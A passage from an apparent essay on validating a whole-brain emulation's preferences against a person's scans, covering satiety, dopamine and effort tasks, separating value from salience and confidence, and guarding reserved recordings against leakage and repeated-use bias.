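If the almond signal falls from 1.9 to 0.3 and the crisp signal from 0.9 to 0.7, in the arbitrary units used earlier, the effect is 1.6 − 0.2 = 1.4. An emulation would show no effect if it gave each snack a fixed score, or if a meal lowered the value of all food equally.

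If the noise on each trial has a standard deviation of 3.5, as assumed for the cake, Ruth would need to see about 150 pictures of each food before the meal and as many after it to have an 80% chance of showing an effect of this size. At six seconds a picture, that is half an hour of scanning before the meal and another half hour after it, which is tedious but possible.

The harder problem is that the emulation has no stomach. The engineers would have to supply the signals a full stomach sends to the brain, including changes in hormones, blood sugar and gut nerve activity. Ruth can help by giving blood samples during the session. But a faithful emulation could still fail because the engineers got these inputs wrong, so failing this test would be weaker evidence against it than failing the one with paperbacks. A pass would be strong evidence for it, because it is hard to see how an emulation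 could lose interest in almonds, and only almonds, for the wrong reasons.

This is probably the session for Ruth to add first, because it is cheap and safe and tests for something that Shiu and colleagues' fly model leaves out.

### Learning on a changed supply of dopamine

Giving people a drug that acts on dopamine tests the mechanism more directly than giving them a meal. Mathias Pessiglione and colleagues published the best-known experiment of this kind in 2006. Some participants took levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, and others took haloperidol, which blocks one type of dopamine receptor. They then learned by trial and error which of two symbols was more likely to win them £1. In another condition, they learned which was more likely to lose them £1.

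People on levodopa came to choose the winning symbol more often than people on haloperidol, but the drugs made no such difference to how well people avoided losses. The striatum's signal for reward prediction error (how much better or worse a result is than the person expected) was also larger on levodopa.

To run this test, Ruth's engineers would raise the amount of dopamine in the emulation and see whether it learned faster from rewards but at the same speed as before from losses. Because they couldn't have tuned the emulation to this result, a pass would suggest that dopamine has roughly the same effects in the emulation as in Ruth. The Digital Brain couldn't be tested this way because it has no dopamine receptors.

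But the evidence for the drug effect comes from comparing groups of people. In one person, the difference between a levodopa day and a placebo day may be smaller than the difference between a good day and a bad one. Ruth would need several days of each, with new symbols every time because she can't learn the same ones twice. She would also need a doctor's supervision, since haloperidol can cause stiffness and restlessness, and levodopa can cause nausea. She might sensibly agree to levodopa and refuse haloperidol. Of the tests on the list, this one could reveal the most about the mechanism, but it is also the most likely to give no clear answer.

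### Squeezing harder for more

The tests so far measure how much Ruth values things and, in some cases, how quickly she learns about them. Only her two grip sessions measure how hard she would work, so the engineers should reserve both.

Pessiglione and colleagues used a similar task in 2007. Participants saw a picture of a pound coin or a penny, and the harder they squeezed a hand grip, the more of that coin they won. They squeezed harder for the pound even when the picture appeared too briefly for them to tell which coin it was. The brain region whose activity varied with the size of the prize in those trials was the ventral pallidum, which receives signals from the ventral striatum and passes them towards the systems that control movement.

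A faulty emulation might lack this path. It could have a perfect value signal in the prefrontal cortex but a tracing error further along. It would then agree that €20 is better than €1, but squeeze equally hard for both. Bidding sessions can't reveal this error, because typing a high bid takes no more effort than typing a low one.

The engineers will already have tuned the emulation's motor cortex to Ruth's finger-tapping sessions, so if the emulation can move a hand normally but doesn't squeeze harder for a bigger prize, the fault probably lies somewhere between valuing the prize and moving the hand. A simulated hand won't be as strong as Ruth's, so they should measure force as a share of each hand's strongest squeeze and compare how much the prize changes it. Imaging studies find that activity in the striatum and the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal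 lobes, reflects how effort reduces the value of a reward, so the engineers should score those regions as well as the force.

Value and effort belong together in the test because damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex can affect motivation as well as valuation. According to *Economic and social values in the brain*, a review of patients with such damage, doctors early on linked problems in this region with apathy, lack of initiative and indecisiveness. An emulation with a small fault there might seem like the original person having a bad day, and the fault might go unnoticed until someone asked the emulation to do something.

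### Salience and confidence

A match in a value region may have nothing to do with wanting, because the same regions respond to other things that usually accompany value. The two that matter most are salience (how much something grabs attention, whether it is good or bad) and confidence (how sure a person is of a choice).

Bartra and colleagues tried to separate value from salience by the shape of the response. In a region that tracks value, the response should be monotonic, with activity rising steadily from a large loss to a small loss, a small win and a large win. In a region that tracks salience, the response is U-shaped, with the most activity for the largest losses and the largest wins. If an experiment offers only wins, the two shapes look the same.

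The shape of the response to value varied between brain regions. Activity in the anterior insula, a fold of cortex beneath the side of the brain, rose with larger wins and with larger losses, as expected of a U-shaped response. Of the studies that found a positive effect of value anywhere in the brain, 56% found one in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, while 16% of the studies that found a negative effect anywhere found a negative one there. For the striatum the figures were 73% and 29%.

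The striatum showed signs of both shapes. In 9 out of 11 studies, the same part of the striatum was more active for worse prospects while people waited to find out whether they would win or lose money. Ruth's ventral striatum might become more active because she is about to lose €10, and an engineer who treated the signal as a measure of wanting would wrongly conclude that she was looking forward to the loss.

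The evidence on the prefrontal cortex is also weaker than it looks. Only 37 of the 206 studies compared losses of different sizes, and 10 of those reported more activity for smaller losses. The reported effects didn't cluster reliably anywhere in the brain. So the case for a monotonic response in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex rests mainly on responses to wins, and on how rarely studies found the opposite.

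A reserved recording that compares large losses with small ones will show whether Ruth's signal follows value or salience. If her signal is lower for a €10 loss than for a €2 loss, it follows value in that range; if it is higher, it follows salience. The same trials will reveal an emulation that has learned salience, however well it did on snacks.

Confidence is harder to separate, because it is U-shaped too. People are sure about the snacks they love and the snacks they hate, and unsure about those in between. Shapiro and Grafton (2020), in *Subjective value then confidence in human ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, offered 28 people money in exchange for an electric shock, 189 times each. The sums ran from one cent to $1.50 and the shocks from mild to as strong as the person would tolerate. From each person's decisions they estimated

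value of offer = a + b × money + c × shock

confidence = (value of offer)²

where c is normally negative. An offer worth 2 to someone and an offer worth −2 both give a confidence of 4, because the person is just as sure about accepting the one as about refusing the other. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex followed value while people considered the offer. When they committed themselves, about four and a half seconds later, it followed confidence, including when they refused.

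Other studies find value and confidence harder to separate. In *Social Information Is Integrated into Value and Confidence Judgments*, activity in one cluster of the medial prefrontal cortex tracked both how much people liked something and how sure they were of it. Bobadilla-Suarez, Guest and Love (2020), in *Subjective value and decision entropy are jointly encoded by aligned gradients*, gave people bets they could win or lose. Regions thought to track value tracked it less strongly than they tracked how far a decision was from a toss-up, which is close to confidence.

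*Neural and computational underpinnings of biased confidence in human reinforcement learning* (2023) reports the most awkward result. In people learning which options to choose, it examined the value region that Bartra and colleagues had identified. When the analysis included both confidence and the value of the chosen option, confidence had a clear effect there and value didn't.

A man who hates almonds as surely as Ruth loves them would have the same confidence signal when he saw them. If the engineers mistook that signal for value and matched it, they could build an emulation of Ruth that was as certain about almonds as she is but disliked them.

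One session can separate all three explanations. Ruth gets offers that combine a prize with an unpleasant noise, and decides whether to accept each one. Using her own earlier decisions, the experimenters choose the amounts so that the loud noise cancels out the large prize, and the faint noise cancels out the small one. If a large prize or a loud noise counts as 3 and a small prize or a faint noise as 1, the offers look like this:

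| Offer | Value (prize − noise) | Salience (prize + noise) | Confidence (value squared) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large prize, faint noise | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Small prize, loud noise | −2 | 4 | 4 |
| Large prize, loud noise | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Small prize, faint noise | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The top two offers differ only in value, and the bottom two differ only in salience. The average of the top two differs from the average of the bottom two only in confidence. Subtracting Ruth's signals for the offers within each pair, and then the average signal for one pair from that for the other, would therefore show whether her signal follows value, salience or confidence. The same three subtractions would show whether the emulation's signal follows the same one.

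*Motivational signals disrupt metacognitive signals in the human ventromedial prefrontal cortex* reports that the confidence signal was strong when people stood to gain money, but broke down when they stood to gain nothing or to lose money. If that also happens with noise, the top two offers could differ in their confidence signal as well as in value. If Shapiro and Grafton are right about the timing, scoring the seconds when Ruth is considering the offer separately from the moment she commits would reduce this risk.

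If Ruth's prefrontal signal turns out to follow confidence, a match in that region would be weak evidence about her wants. The engineers would still have her choices and the record of how hard she squeezed, and would rely more on those.

### Dividing up Ruth's sessions

Ruth could make all the recordings described here in about fourteen more sessions, which would take about a year and a half at the rate of her first twenty. The table shows how her engineers might then use all 34 sessions. The engineers use development sessions while they work, to catch mistakes and choose between versions of the emulation. They don't tune the free parameters to these sessions, but they can't use them as an independent test either.

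| Recordings | Sessions | Use | Fault they might reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest, films, stories, word lists, finger tapping | 14, already made | Tuning | |
| Bids for familiar snacks | 2, already made | Development | Missing or reversed value signal |
| Bids for familiar snacks | 2, already made | Reserved | Overfitting to the development sessions |
| Squeezing a grip for prizes | 2, already made | Reserved | No route from value to action |
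| Looking at goods or judging their age, then surprise choices | 2 new | Reserved | Value signal only when bidding |
| Bids for books, gambles and train tickets | 2 new | Reserved | Tastes limited to snacks |
| Less money soon or more money later | 2 new | Reserved | An average person's patience |
| Eating almonds until she has had enough | 2 new | Reserved | Wants that never change |
| Prizes combined with unpleasant noise | 2 new | Reserved | Salience or confidence in place of value |
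| Learning on levodopa or placebo | 4 new | Reserved | Dopamine with the wrong effects |

The reserved sessions include Ruth's real choices, which the engineers should keep as secret as the scans. She could add choices from ordinary life, such as what she orders in restaurants or gives to charity. These cost almost nothing to collect and cover far more of what she cares about, although nobody scans her while she makes them.

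Fourteen sessions is a generous share of the data for tuning, but the films in those sessions still evoke some wanting. Ruth may adore one of the actors, for example, and tuning to her response will shape the emulation's reward circuits a little. That is acceptable as long as the films don't feature the things she chooses between in the reserved sessions.

If she can manage only four new sessions, the satiety and noise sessions are the best choice. They test for the two easiest mistakes to make, an emulation whose wants are fixed and one whose value signal tracks something other than value. If she has already died and only the original twenty sessions exist, the engineers should still reserve the grip sessions and two of the bidding sessions. They would have no good way to tell value from salience, and should say so when they report the result.

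### What the engineers give up

A serious drawback of this plan is that the engineers tune the emulation on recordings of Ruth seeing, hearing, remembering and moving, and almost nothing in those recordings determines how strongly her ventral striatum should respond to an almond. For the reward circuits, they have to rely on her anatomy and on molecular measurements. They can trace the wiring, label receptors in the preserved tissue, and borrow typical firing rates from other people or from animals. While Ruth is alive, they can also use PET scans to estimate how many dopamine receptors of some types she has in each region.

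That may not be enough. Ruth's emulation could have accurate wiring and plausible receptors but show no interest in anything, much as Liu's mushroom-body model didn't learn when Liu required it to match the imaging data. The two development sessions would at least reveal this. The engineers could then look for a missing mechanism, but they would be tempted to turn up the dopamine until the almond signal appeared.

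Other people's recordings can fill part of the gap. Thousands of people have bid for snacks in scanners, and the engineers could use such recordings to set the general behaviour of human reward circuits before they fit the emulation to Ruth. The recordings would show how a striatum normally responds to a reward without revealing anything about Ruth, but using them would make the comparison with the average stranger even more important.

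Even with this help, an emulation built this way will probably be a slightly worse copy of Ruth than one tuned on all 34 sessions. It is reasonable to ask her whether she would accept that in exchange for a better test.

### Testing before her wants change

Ruth's wants will also change on their own. If she finishes her recordings at 60 and dies at 84, the emulation will start from her brain at 84. She may have stopped liking almonds years earlier, in which case a perfect emulation would fail the almond test. The simplest protection is for her to repeat a short set of choices every year or two, which doesn't need a scanner, and to come back for a few scans in old age. The engineers could then score the emulation only on preferences that lasted, or use her most recent answers for those that changed.

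The upload may change the person's motivations again, so Linssen and Koene suggest running a first set of tests directly afterwards. The results would then mostly reflect the effects of the new hardware, because the emulation would not yet have had time to rethink who it is.

That argument is especially strong for wants. Waking up in a computer shouldn't change someone's memory of her first school much, but it might change her interest in food. It might also change her willingness to wait for money, if she expects to live for a very long time or doesn't know whether anyone will pay for her electricity next month.

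Choices between familiar things should be tested first because they take a few minutes. The tests with eating and levodopa should come last because they change the emulation's state. The engineers could instead save a copy of the emulation at the start and run every test from that copy. But they would be starting and stopping something that might be a person, and Linssen and Koene point out that there is no agreement yet on the moral status of an upload.

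In an early test, the emulation may be frightened or confused. Ruth's recordings come from ordinary afternoons, and her value signals might have looked quite different on a very distressing day. The engineers can make the situation as ordinary as possible by giving the emulation a simulated body that is fed and rested and placing it in a simulated scanner Ruth remembers. If the emulation still fails, they won't know whether it was built badly or was upset.

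Passing on the first day also doesn't show that the emulation will keep wanting what Ruth wanted. If it has lost interest in food a month later, the cause could be its new life, which might have changed Ruth in the same way, or a fault in how the emulated synapses change with experience, which would gradually alter her tastes. The engineers could run one copy with the hunger signals of a normal body and another without them. If only the copy without them stopped caring about almonds, the missing signals would be the likely cause. If both did, the engineers would have reason to suspect the synapses.

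## Keeping reserved recordings clean, and the case for using them all

Ruth's engineers could reserve eighteen sessions and still have no independent test by the time they need one, because information from those sessions could reach the emulation first. This is called leakage, and most of the ways it can happen don't involve cheating. Ruth might live for decades after her first scans, which would leave plenty of time for it.

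### How the information gets out

Suppose the engineers reserve every tenth trial of a bidding session. Over an hour Ruth's attention fades and the scanner's readings drift up or down, so trial 50 resembles trials 49 and 51 even when the snacks differ. An emulation that has matched this drift in the tuning trials will also get the reserved trials partly right.

Slow drift in a neuron's firing rate can even look like a value signal. Many studies had reported neurons in the striatum whose firing follows the value of one particular action. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, simulated a subject learning which of two actions paid off more often, with the odds changing several times during the session. They then simulated 20,000 neurons whose firing rates wandered at random, independently of the task. A standard analysis classed 42% of these as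 value neurons, when slightly under 10% would be expected by chance. The learned value of an action and a wandering firing rate both change gradually, so they will often happen to rise or fall together over a session.

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein found no action-value neurons when they analyzed real recordings with a method that avoids this problem. *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* discusses their argument and agrees that correlations between neural activity and value are often hard to establish because both fluctuate slowly.

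Ruth's engineers can avoid most of this by reserving whole sessions from different days. They can also compare the emulation's output for one session with Ruth's recording from another, in which she saw other snacks in a different order. Any remaining match must come from drift common to her sessions.

Information can also leak while the engineers clean up the scans. They have to correct for head movement, align the sessions and estimate how quickly blood flow responds in Ruth's brain. If they do this for all 34 sessions at once, which is convenient, and choose the blood-flow settings that work best across them, the reserved sessions help to set numbers that the emulation's calculated BOLD signal depends on. The safe procedure is to estimate these settings from the tuning sessions and apply them unchanged to the reserved ones.

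Some leaks matter far more than others. Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, deliberately introduced several leaks and measured their effects. They used resting fMRI scans to predict young people's age, reasoning test scores and attention problems. The version without leakage selected the most useful 5% of brain connections from the training data only. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual values in one of their four datasets, which had up to 605 participants.

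| Version | Attention problems | Reasoning | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Connections selected using the test data too | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.83 |
| 20% of participants duplicated | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| Other variables corrected for using the test data too | −0.05 | 0.21 | 0.78 |

Using the whole dataset to correct for differences between scanning sites changed almost nothing, and the leak in the last row made the results look worse than they were. Selecting connections with the test data inflated results most where the scans contained no usable information, raising a correlation from 0.01 to 0.48. This is a problem for Ruth's engineers, because the part of her value signal that is peculiar to her is weak, and leakage inflates weak results the most. The leak also changed what the models learned, as the weights in the leaky models correlated with those in the clean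 ones at only 0.39 to 0.72, depending on the dataset and on what they were predicting.

Information from the reserved recordings can also reach the emulation through the engineers. An engineer who has seen a graph of Ruth's satiety session knows that Ruth's interest in almonds collapses after a bagful. Even without copying any numbers from the graph, the engineer may choose, from three reasonable ways to model hunger, the one with the strongest effect. Information can also get in through software. If Ruth donated her scans to a public archive, and someone trained a general model of the human brain on that archive, engineers who started from this model would be using her reserved sessions without knowing it.

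Even the list of stimuli can reveal information about Ruth. In the sessions that combine prizes with unpleasant noise, the experimenters choose amounts of each that cancel out for her in particular, so an engineer can work out from the list of offers how much she dislikes the noise, without seeing any scans. The experimenters can hide this by mixing in offers they chose for other people.

### Picking the best of twenty

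Repeated use also spoils a test. Suppose the engineers have built 20 versions of the emulation that are equally good, each with a true score of 0.30 on Ruth's reserved recordings. The test measures each score with a standard error of 0.1, which is roughly what 85 independent trials would give. The measured scores scatter around 0.30 and the engineers pick the highest. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the highest of 20 is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true value:

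expected score of the winner = 0.30 + 1.87 × 0.1 ≈ 0.49

The best-scoring of the 20 candidates is no better than the others and would score about 0.30 on new recordings, so picking the highest score inflated its result by 0.19. This inflation grows slowly with the number of candidates, from 0.12 for the best of five to 0.25 for the best of a hundred. It is smaller when the candidates are versions of the same emulation, because they would probably make similar errors on the same trials. If their errors correlate at 0.75, the inflation for 20 versions halves to about 0.09.

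These errors are large for this purpose, because a perfect emulation of Ruth would score only 0.38 in the earlier example once the group average is subtracted. The engineers could reach half that score by picking the best of 20 versions that had learned nothing personal about her.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show that a test set can become unreliable even when the analyst uses it only for double-checking. They generated 10,000 training items and 10,000 test items, each with 10,000 random measurements and a random label, so no method could predict the labels with better than 50% accuracy. Their simulated analyst kept the measurements that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest. The combination's reported accuracy on the test set was over 63%. Ruth's engineers would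 repeat this mistake if they checked each proposed mechanism against the reserved sessions, kept the ones that helped, and then reported the finished emulation's score on those sessions.

The temptation to tune on reserved recordings is greatest after the emulation fails a test. Suppose it doesn't lose interest in almonds after a meal, and the engineers strengthen the effect of the gut hormones until it does. The satiety session is now tuning data, so the new match is weak evidence that the emulation is accurate, as with any tuned signal.

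Repeated attempts also weaken the test, even if the engineers don't look at what went wrong. In the earlier example, 80% of faithful emulations and 10% of unfaithful ones passed the reserved sessions, so a pass multiplied the odds of faithfulness by 8. Suppose the engineers may submit up to five versions, and each passes independently at those rates. At least one will pass 41% of the time if all are unfaithful, and almost always if all are faithful. A pass now multiplies the odds by only 2.4, which raises the probability of faithfulness from 0.2 to 0.38 instead of 0.67.

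Engineers should still learn from a failed test, since it may be their best clue to where the fault lies. But they then need different recordings for the next test.

### Locks, pass marks and custodians

The simplest protection is to encrypt the reserved recordings and open them only once. Ruth has at least two reserved sessions of each kind, so the engineers could divide the eighteen sessions into two batches of nine, each with its own key. If the emulation fails on the first batch, they can use that batch to find the fault and save the second for the repaired version.

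Before anyone opens a batch, the engineers should write down what score counts as a pass, which brain regions and which seconds of each trial they will score, whom they will compare Ruth with, and when they will discard a trial for head movement. Each of these decisions could reasonably go either way. Seven such decisions with two options each give 128 possible analyses, and an engineer who makes them after seeing the results can choose the most flattering analysis without feeling dishonest.

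An outside custodian can hold the keys and score the emulation. The engineers would hand it over, and the custodian would run it through Ruth's sessions and report the result. This also solves the problem of the revealing stimuli, because the engineers never see the offers. The custodian would have to outlast most research projects, so it may be wise to split each key among a hospital, a university and a notary.

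*A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs* describes attempts to diagnose autism from resting fMRI scans. Studies that added questionnaire data reported accuracies of 95% to 100%. In a blind challenge, where entrants couldn't see the test set, the best entries scored about 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They scored 0.72 on scans from another site that came in after the challenge closed. Leakage may not explain the whole gap between the studies and the challenge, because the challenge score isn't accuracy and the questionnaires may contain much of what doctors use for the diagnosis. The drop from 0.80 to 0.72 illustrates that even a clean test measures performance only on people and scanners like those in it.

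### The reusable holdout

Opening recordings only once is safe but wasteful, so Dwork and colleagues designed a way to consult them many times. Their method, Thresholdout, would work like this if a custodian used it to score how often the emulation predicts Ruth's choices:

1. The engineers submit a version of the emulation.
2. The custodian calculates its success rate on the tuning sessions and on the reserved sessions.
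3. If the two rates differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 percentage points, the custodian reports only the tuning rate. A little random noise blurs the threshold.
4. If they differ by more, the custodian reports the reserved rate, again with some noise, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget reaches zero, the custodian gives no more answers.

Suppose a version predicts 85% of the tuning choices and 83% of the reserved ones. The engineers get back 85% and learn only that the version hasn't badly overfitted. If it predicts just 60% of the reserved choices, they get back something like 61% and use up one unit of the budget.

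The method works because engineers can only overfit to what they learn about the reserved recordings. They learn almost nothing from most answers, and the noise hides the influence of any single trial. The idea comes from differential privacy, a way of publishing statistics about a group without exposing any one member. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout's reported accuracy was never off by more than about 0.04. When Dwork and colleagues made 20 of the measurements informative, the analyst could still use Thresholdout to find a good classifier.

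Ruth's recordings don't suit it. The mathematical guarantee assumes that the reserved items are independent, and Ruth's neighbouring trials aren't. The budget would also run out quickly, because the engineers reserved some sessions for being different from the tuning sessions. A faithful emulation might predict her choices between snacks better than those between paperbacks without having overfitted, and every such difference would use up budget.

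The guarantee also needs an enormous amount of data. Suppose the engineers want to ask 100 questions with a budget of five and have a 95% chance that every answer is within 0.1 of the truth. By Dwork and colleagues' formula, they would need about seven million reserved trials. Dwork and colleagues say the settings in their proof aren't meant for direct use. Their own experiment used looser ones but still had 10,000 reserved items, and Ruth will probably have a few thousand. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) adds that the number of bad hypotheses the method can handle grows only with the square of the number of reserved items.

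A cruder method from the same work by Dwork and colleagues would suit Ruth better. The custodian answers only "pass" or "fail", and the guarantee doesn't require independent trials. If the engineers stop at the first pass, every earlier answer was "fail", so the answers can't have carried any detail of the recordings into the next version. If each version has a 1% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of four does so is at most 4%.

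This protects against luck but not against clever guessing. After two failures, the engineers might suspect that hunger was the problem and add a satiety effect that would suit almost anyone. The custodian would catch this only if the scoring included the comparison with strangers.

### Too few recordings to spare

All these precautions protect the test but leave fewer recordings for tuning the emulation. Ruth will leave at most 34 sessions, and nobody can record more after the laboratory has cut her brain into sections. Tuning on only 14 of them leaves the emulation's reward circuits poorly constrained, and Ruth might prefer an emulation that was more likely to want what she wanted over one that had been tested more rigorously.

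The strongest evidence for fitting a model to all the available data comes from hydrology. Arsenault, Brissette and Martel (2018), in *The hazards of split-sample validation in hydrological model calibration*, reported that calibrating a river model on the full flow record was more robust than splitting the record between calibration and validation. Shen, Tolson and Mai (2022), in *Time to Update the Split‐Sample Approach in Hydrological Model Calibration*, tested this on a much larger scale, with two models and 35 years of data from 463 US catchments.

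They pretended to be building the models in a particular year, such as 1990, with ten years of records available. Across several such years, they tried 50 ways of dividing the records between calibration and validation, then used each model to predict the years that followed, which had not been used to build any of the models. Calibrating on older data and validating on newer data, which is common practice, gave worse predictions in every analysis. Calibrating on all the data and skipping validation was the most robust choice.

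Bierkens (2022), an editor at the journal that published the study, found it convincing and expected it to shake up hydrologic practice, but thought the conclusion needed testing with other types of model. Shen's doctoral thesis, *Rethinking the Split-Sample Approach in Hydrological Model Calibration* (2023), added a second experiment with 44 ways of splitting the data. He recommends that hydrologists who still run a validation recalibrate on all the data afterwards, before using the model. He also tried replacing the validation period with a stricter measure of fit during calibration, which showed some promise for identifying unacceptable models.

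In *On how data are partitioned in model development and evaluation*, Maier, Zheng and colleagues (2023) defend keeping separate data for evaluation, although Mai is one of them. They compare a model to a student. If the exam questions are the same as the homework, the teacher can't tell whether the student has understood the subject or memorised the answers. But they also say that a model's development data must include every relevant kind of event, because a student who has studied only groundwater won't become a competent hydrologist. That counts against tuning Ruth's emulation on films and finger tapping and then testing it on wants. As a compromise, they suggest that modellers first split the data repeatedly to check for overfitting and, if they find none, calibrate the final model on all the data.

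Shen and colleagues' result doesn't show that Ruth's engineers can do without a test. They could tell that validation was dispensable only because they had kept the later years away from every model. In effect, they tested the method of calibrating on all available data on 463 catchments, so that other hydrologists could use it without repeating the test. No one has tested a method of building human emulations on that many people. The river models were also relatively simple, and they had to predict the same rivers a few years later. An emulation has far more ways to match its tuning data for the wrong reasons, and it will have to work in a new body as well as on new days.

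Their result does show that holding data back has a downside, which can be large even for a model with few parameters. It could be much larger for an emulation whose reward circuits the engineers have barely tuned.

### Testing the procedure instead of the emulation

Cross-validation uses every recording for both tuning and testing. The engineers divide the recordings into parts, tune on all but one, test on the part they left out, and repeat until they have tested on each part once. For Ruth the parts should be whole tasks rather than random trials. With eight kinds of valuation session, the engineers would tune the emulation eight times, once without the snack bids, once without the grip sessions and so on. The average score would estimate how well their tuning procedure works for a kind of valuation left out of the tuning. The individual scores would be useful too, because if the emulation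 fails only on the satiety session, nothing else in her recordings can stand in for it.

At the end they would have eight slightly different emulations. The natural next step would be to tune a ninth on all of Ruth's recordings and run that one, but nobody could test it, because there would be no recordings left to test it on.

*Cross-validation* (Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2021) proved that, for ordinary linear regression, cross-validation estimates the average error of models fitted to other datasets from the same source, rather than the error of the model in hand. Suppose Ruth sees the same 40 snacks on Monday and Tuesday, and the engineers fit a linear model to each day's readings. They could judge Monday's model just as well by cross-validating Tuesday's data as by cross-validating Monday's. The error of Monday's model depends on its fitted weights, while its cross-validation score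 depends only on how the readings scatter around the fit, and with normally distributed noise the two are independent.

They found the same for a single split followed by a refit on all the data, though they consider the effect too small to be a practical concern there. With an emulation it could be serious, because tuning can produce very different models. Some of Lappalainen and colleagues' 50 fly models, for instance, had T4c cells that preferred the wrong direction. An average over all 50 would describe the procedure correctly, but it wouldn't show whether a fifty-first model had the same fault.

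Cross-validation can also make a score look more certain than it is. Bates and colleagues simulated a study with 90 observations and 1,000 possible predictors. Confidence intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to miss it only 10% of the time. The errors aren't independent, because each observation is also used to fit models that are tested on other observations. Bates and colleagues correct for this with nested cross-validation, which runs further rounds of cross-validation inside the first. This takes little computation for a regression, but for a simulated human brain it could mean dozens of extra tunings.

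### Three policies for Ruth's recordings

The engineers have three options. They could reserve recordings permanently, rotate them through cross-validation, or test the emulation and then refit it on everything.

| | Reserve permanently | Rotate | Refit after testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions used to tune the final emulation | 14 | 34 | 34 |
| Number of full tunings | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| What has passed a test | The final emulation | The tuning procedure | An earlier version |
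| Main risk | Poorly set reward circuits | A bad final tuning that nobody notices | A refit that spoils a good emulation |

Permanent reservation makes sense if the engineers would refuse to run an emulation that failed the test. Suppose an emulation has a 50% chance of being faithful if they tune it on everything and 40% if they tune it on 14 sessions, and that, as before, 80% of faithful emulations and 10% of unfaithful ones pass. If they tune on 14 sessions and run the emulation only if it passes, they have a 32% chance of running a faithful one, a 6% chance of running an unfaithful one and a 62% chance of running nothing. If they tune on everything and run the result without a test, they have a 50% chance of running an unfaithful one.

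Which policy is better depends on how bad it would be to run an unfaithful Ruth. Suppose running a faithful emulation is worth 1, running an unfaithful one is worth −c, and running nothing is worth 0. Then holding some recordings back is worth 0.32 − 0.06c and using them all is worth 0.5 − 0.5c, so holding some back is better if c is above about 0.4. These figures are invented, but I expect most people would put c well above 0.4 for a being that would inherit Ruth's house, her sister's trust and possibly a set of wants that make it miserable. If the engineers intend to run the emulation whatever the test shows, holding recordings back won't prevent an unfaithful one from being run, and they should use all the data.

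Rotation is most useful while engineers are still choosing a method. They can rotate recordings from mice, synthetic brains or people who have agreed to it, and find out which kinds of session matter most. Rotation is a poor basis for a decision about Ruth herself, because the engineers see all her recordings and will adjust their methods to suit them.

Refitting an emulation to all the recordings after the test is defensible once the procedure has a good track record. Engineers could establish one in mice by recording each animal for longer than they need, refitting its emulation, and checking the refitted version against the extra recordings. If refitting nearly always improved the emulation, it would be reasonable to expect the same for Ruth. There would be no such track record in people for the first human emulation, so it is better to hold its reserved recordings back permanently.

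The engineers can reduce the risk of a refit by starting from the version that passed and limiting how far each parameter can move. They can then give both versions several thousand choices that aren't in any of Ruth's recordings. If the two agree almost every time, most of the earlier evidence also applies to the refitted version. If they often disagree, the engineers can't tell which is right.

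Leaving the satiety and noise sessions out of the refit would be safer still. The engineers would test the first version on the other fourteen reserved sessions, tune the second on thirty sessions, and have a custodian score it on the last four. They should also keep the first version, so that if the refitted emulation fails, they still have one that passed.
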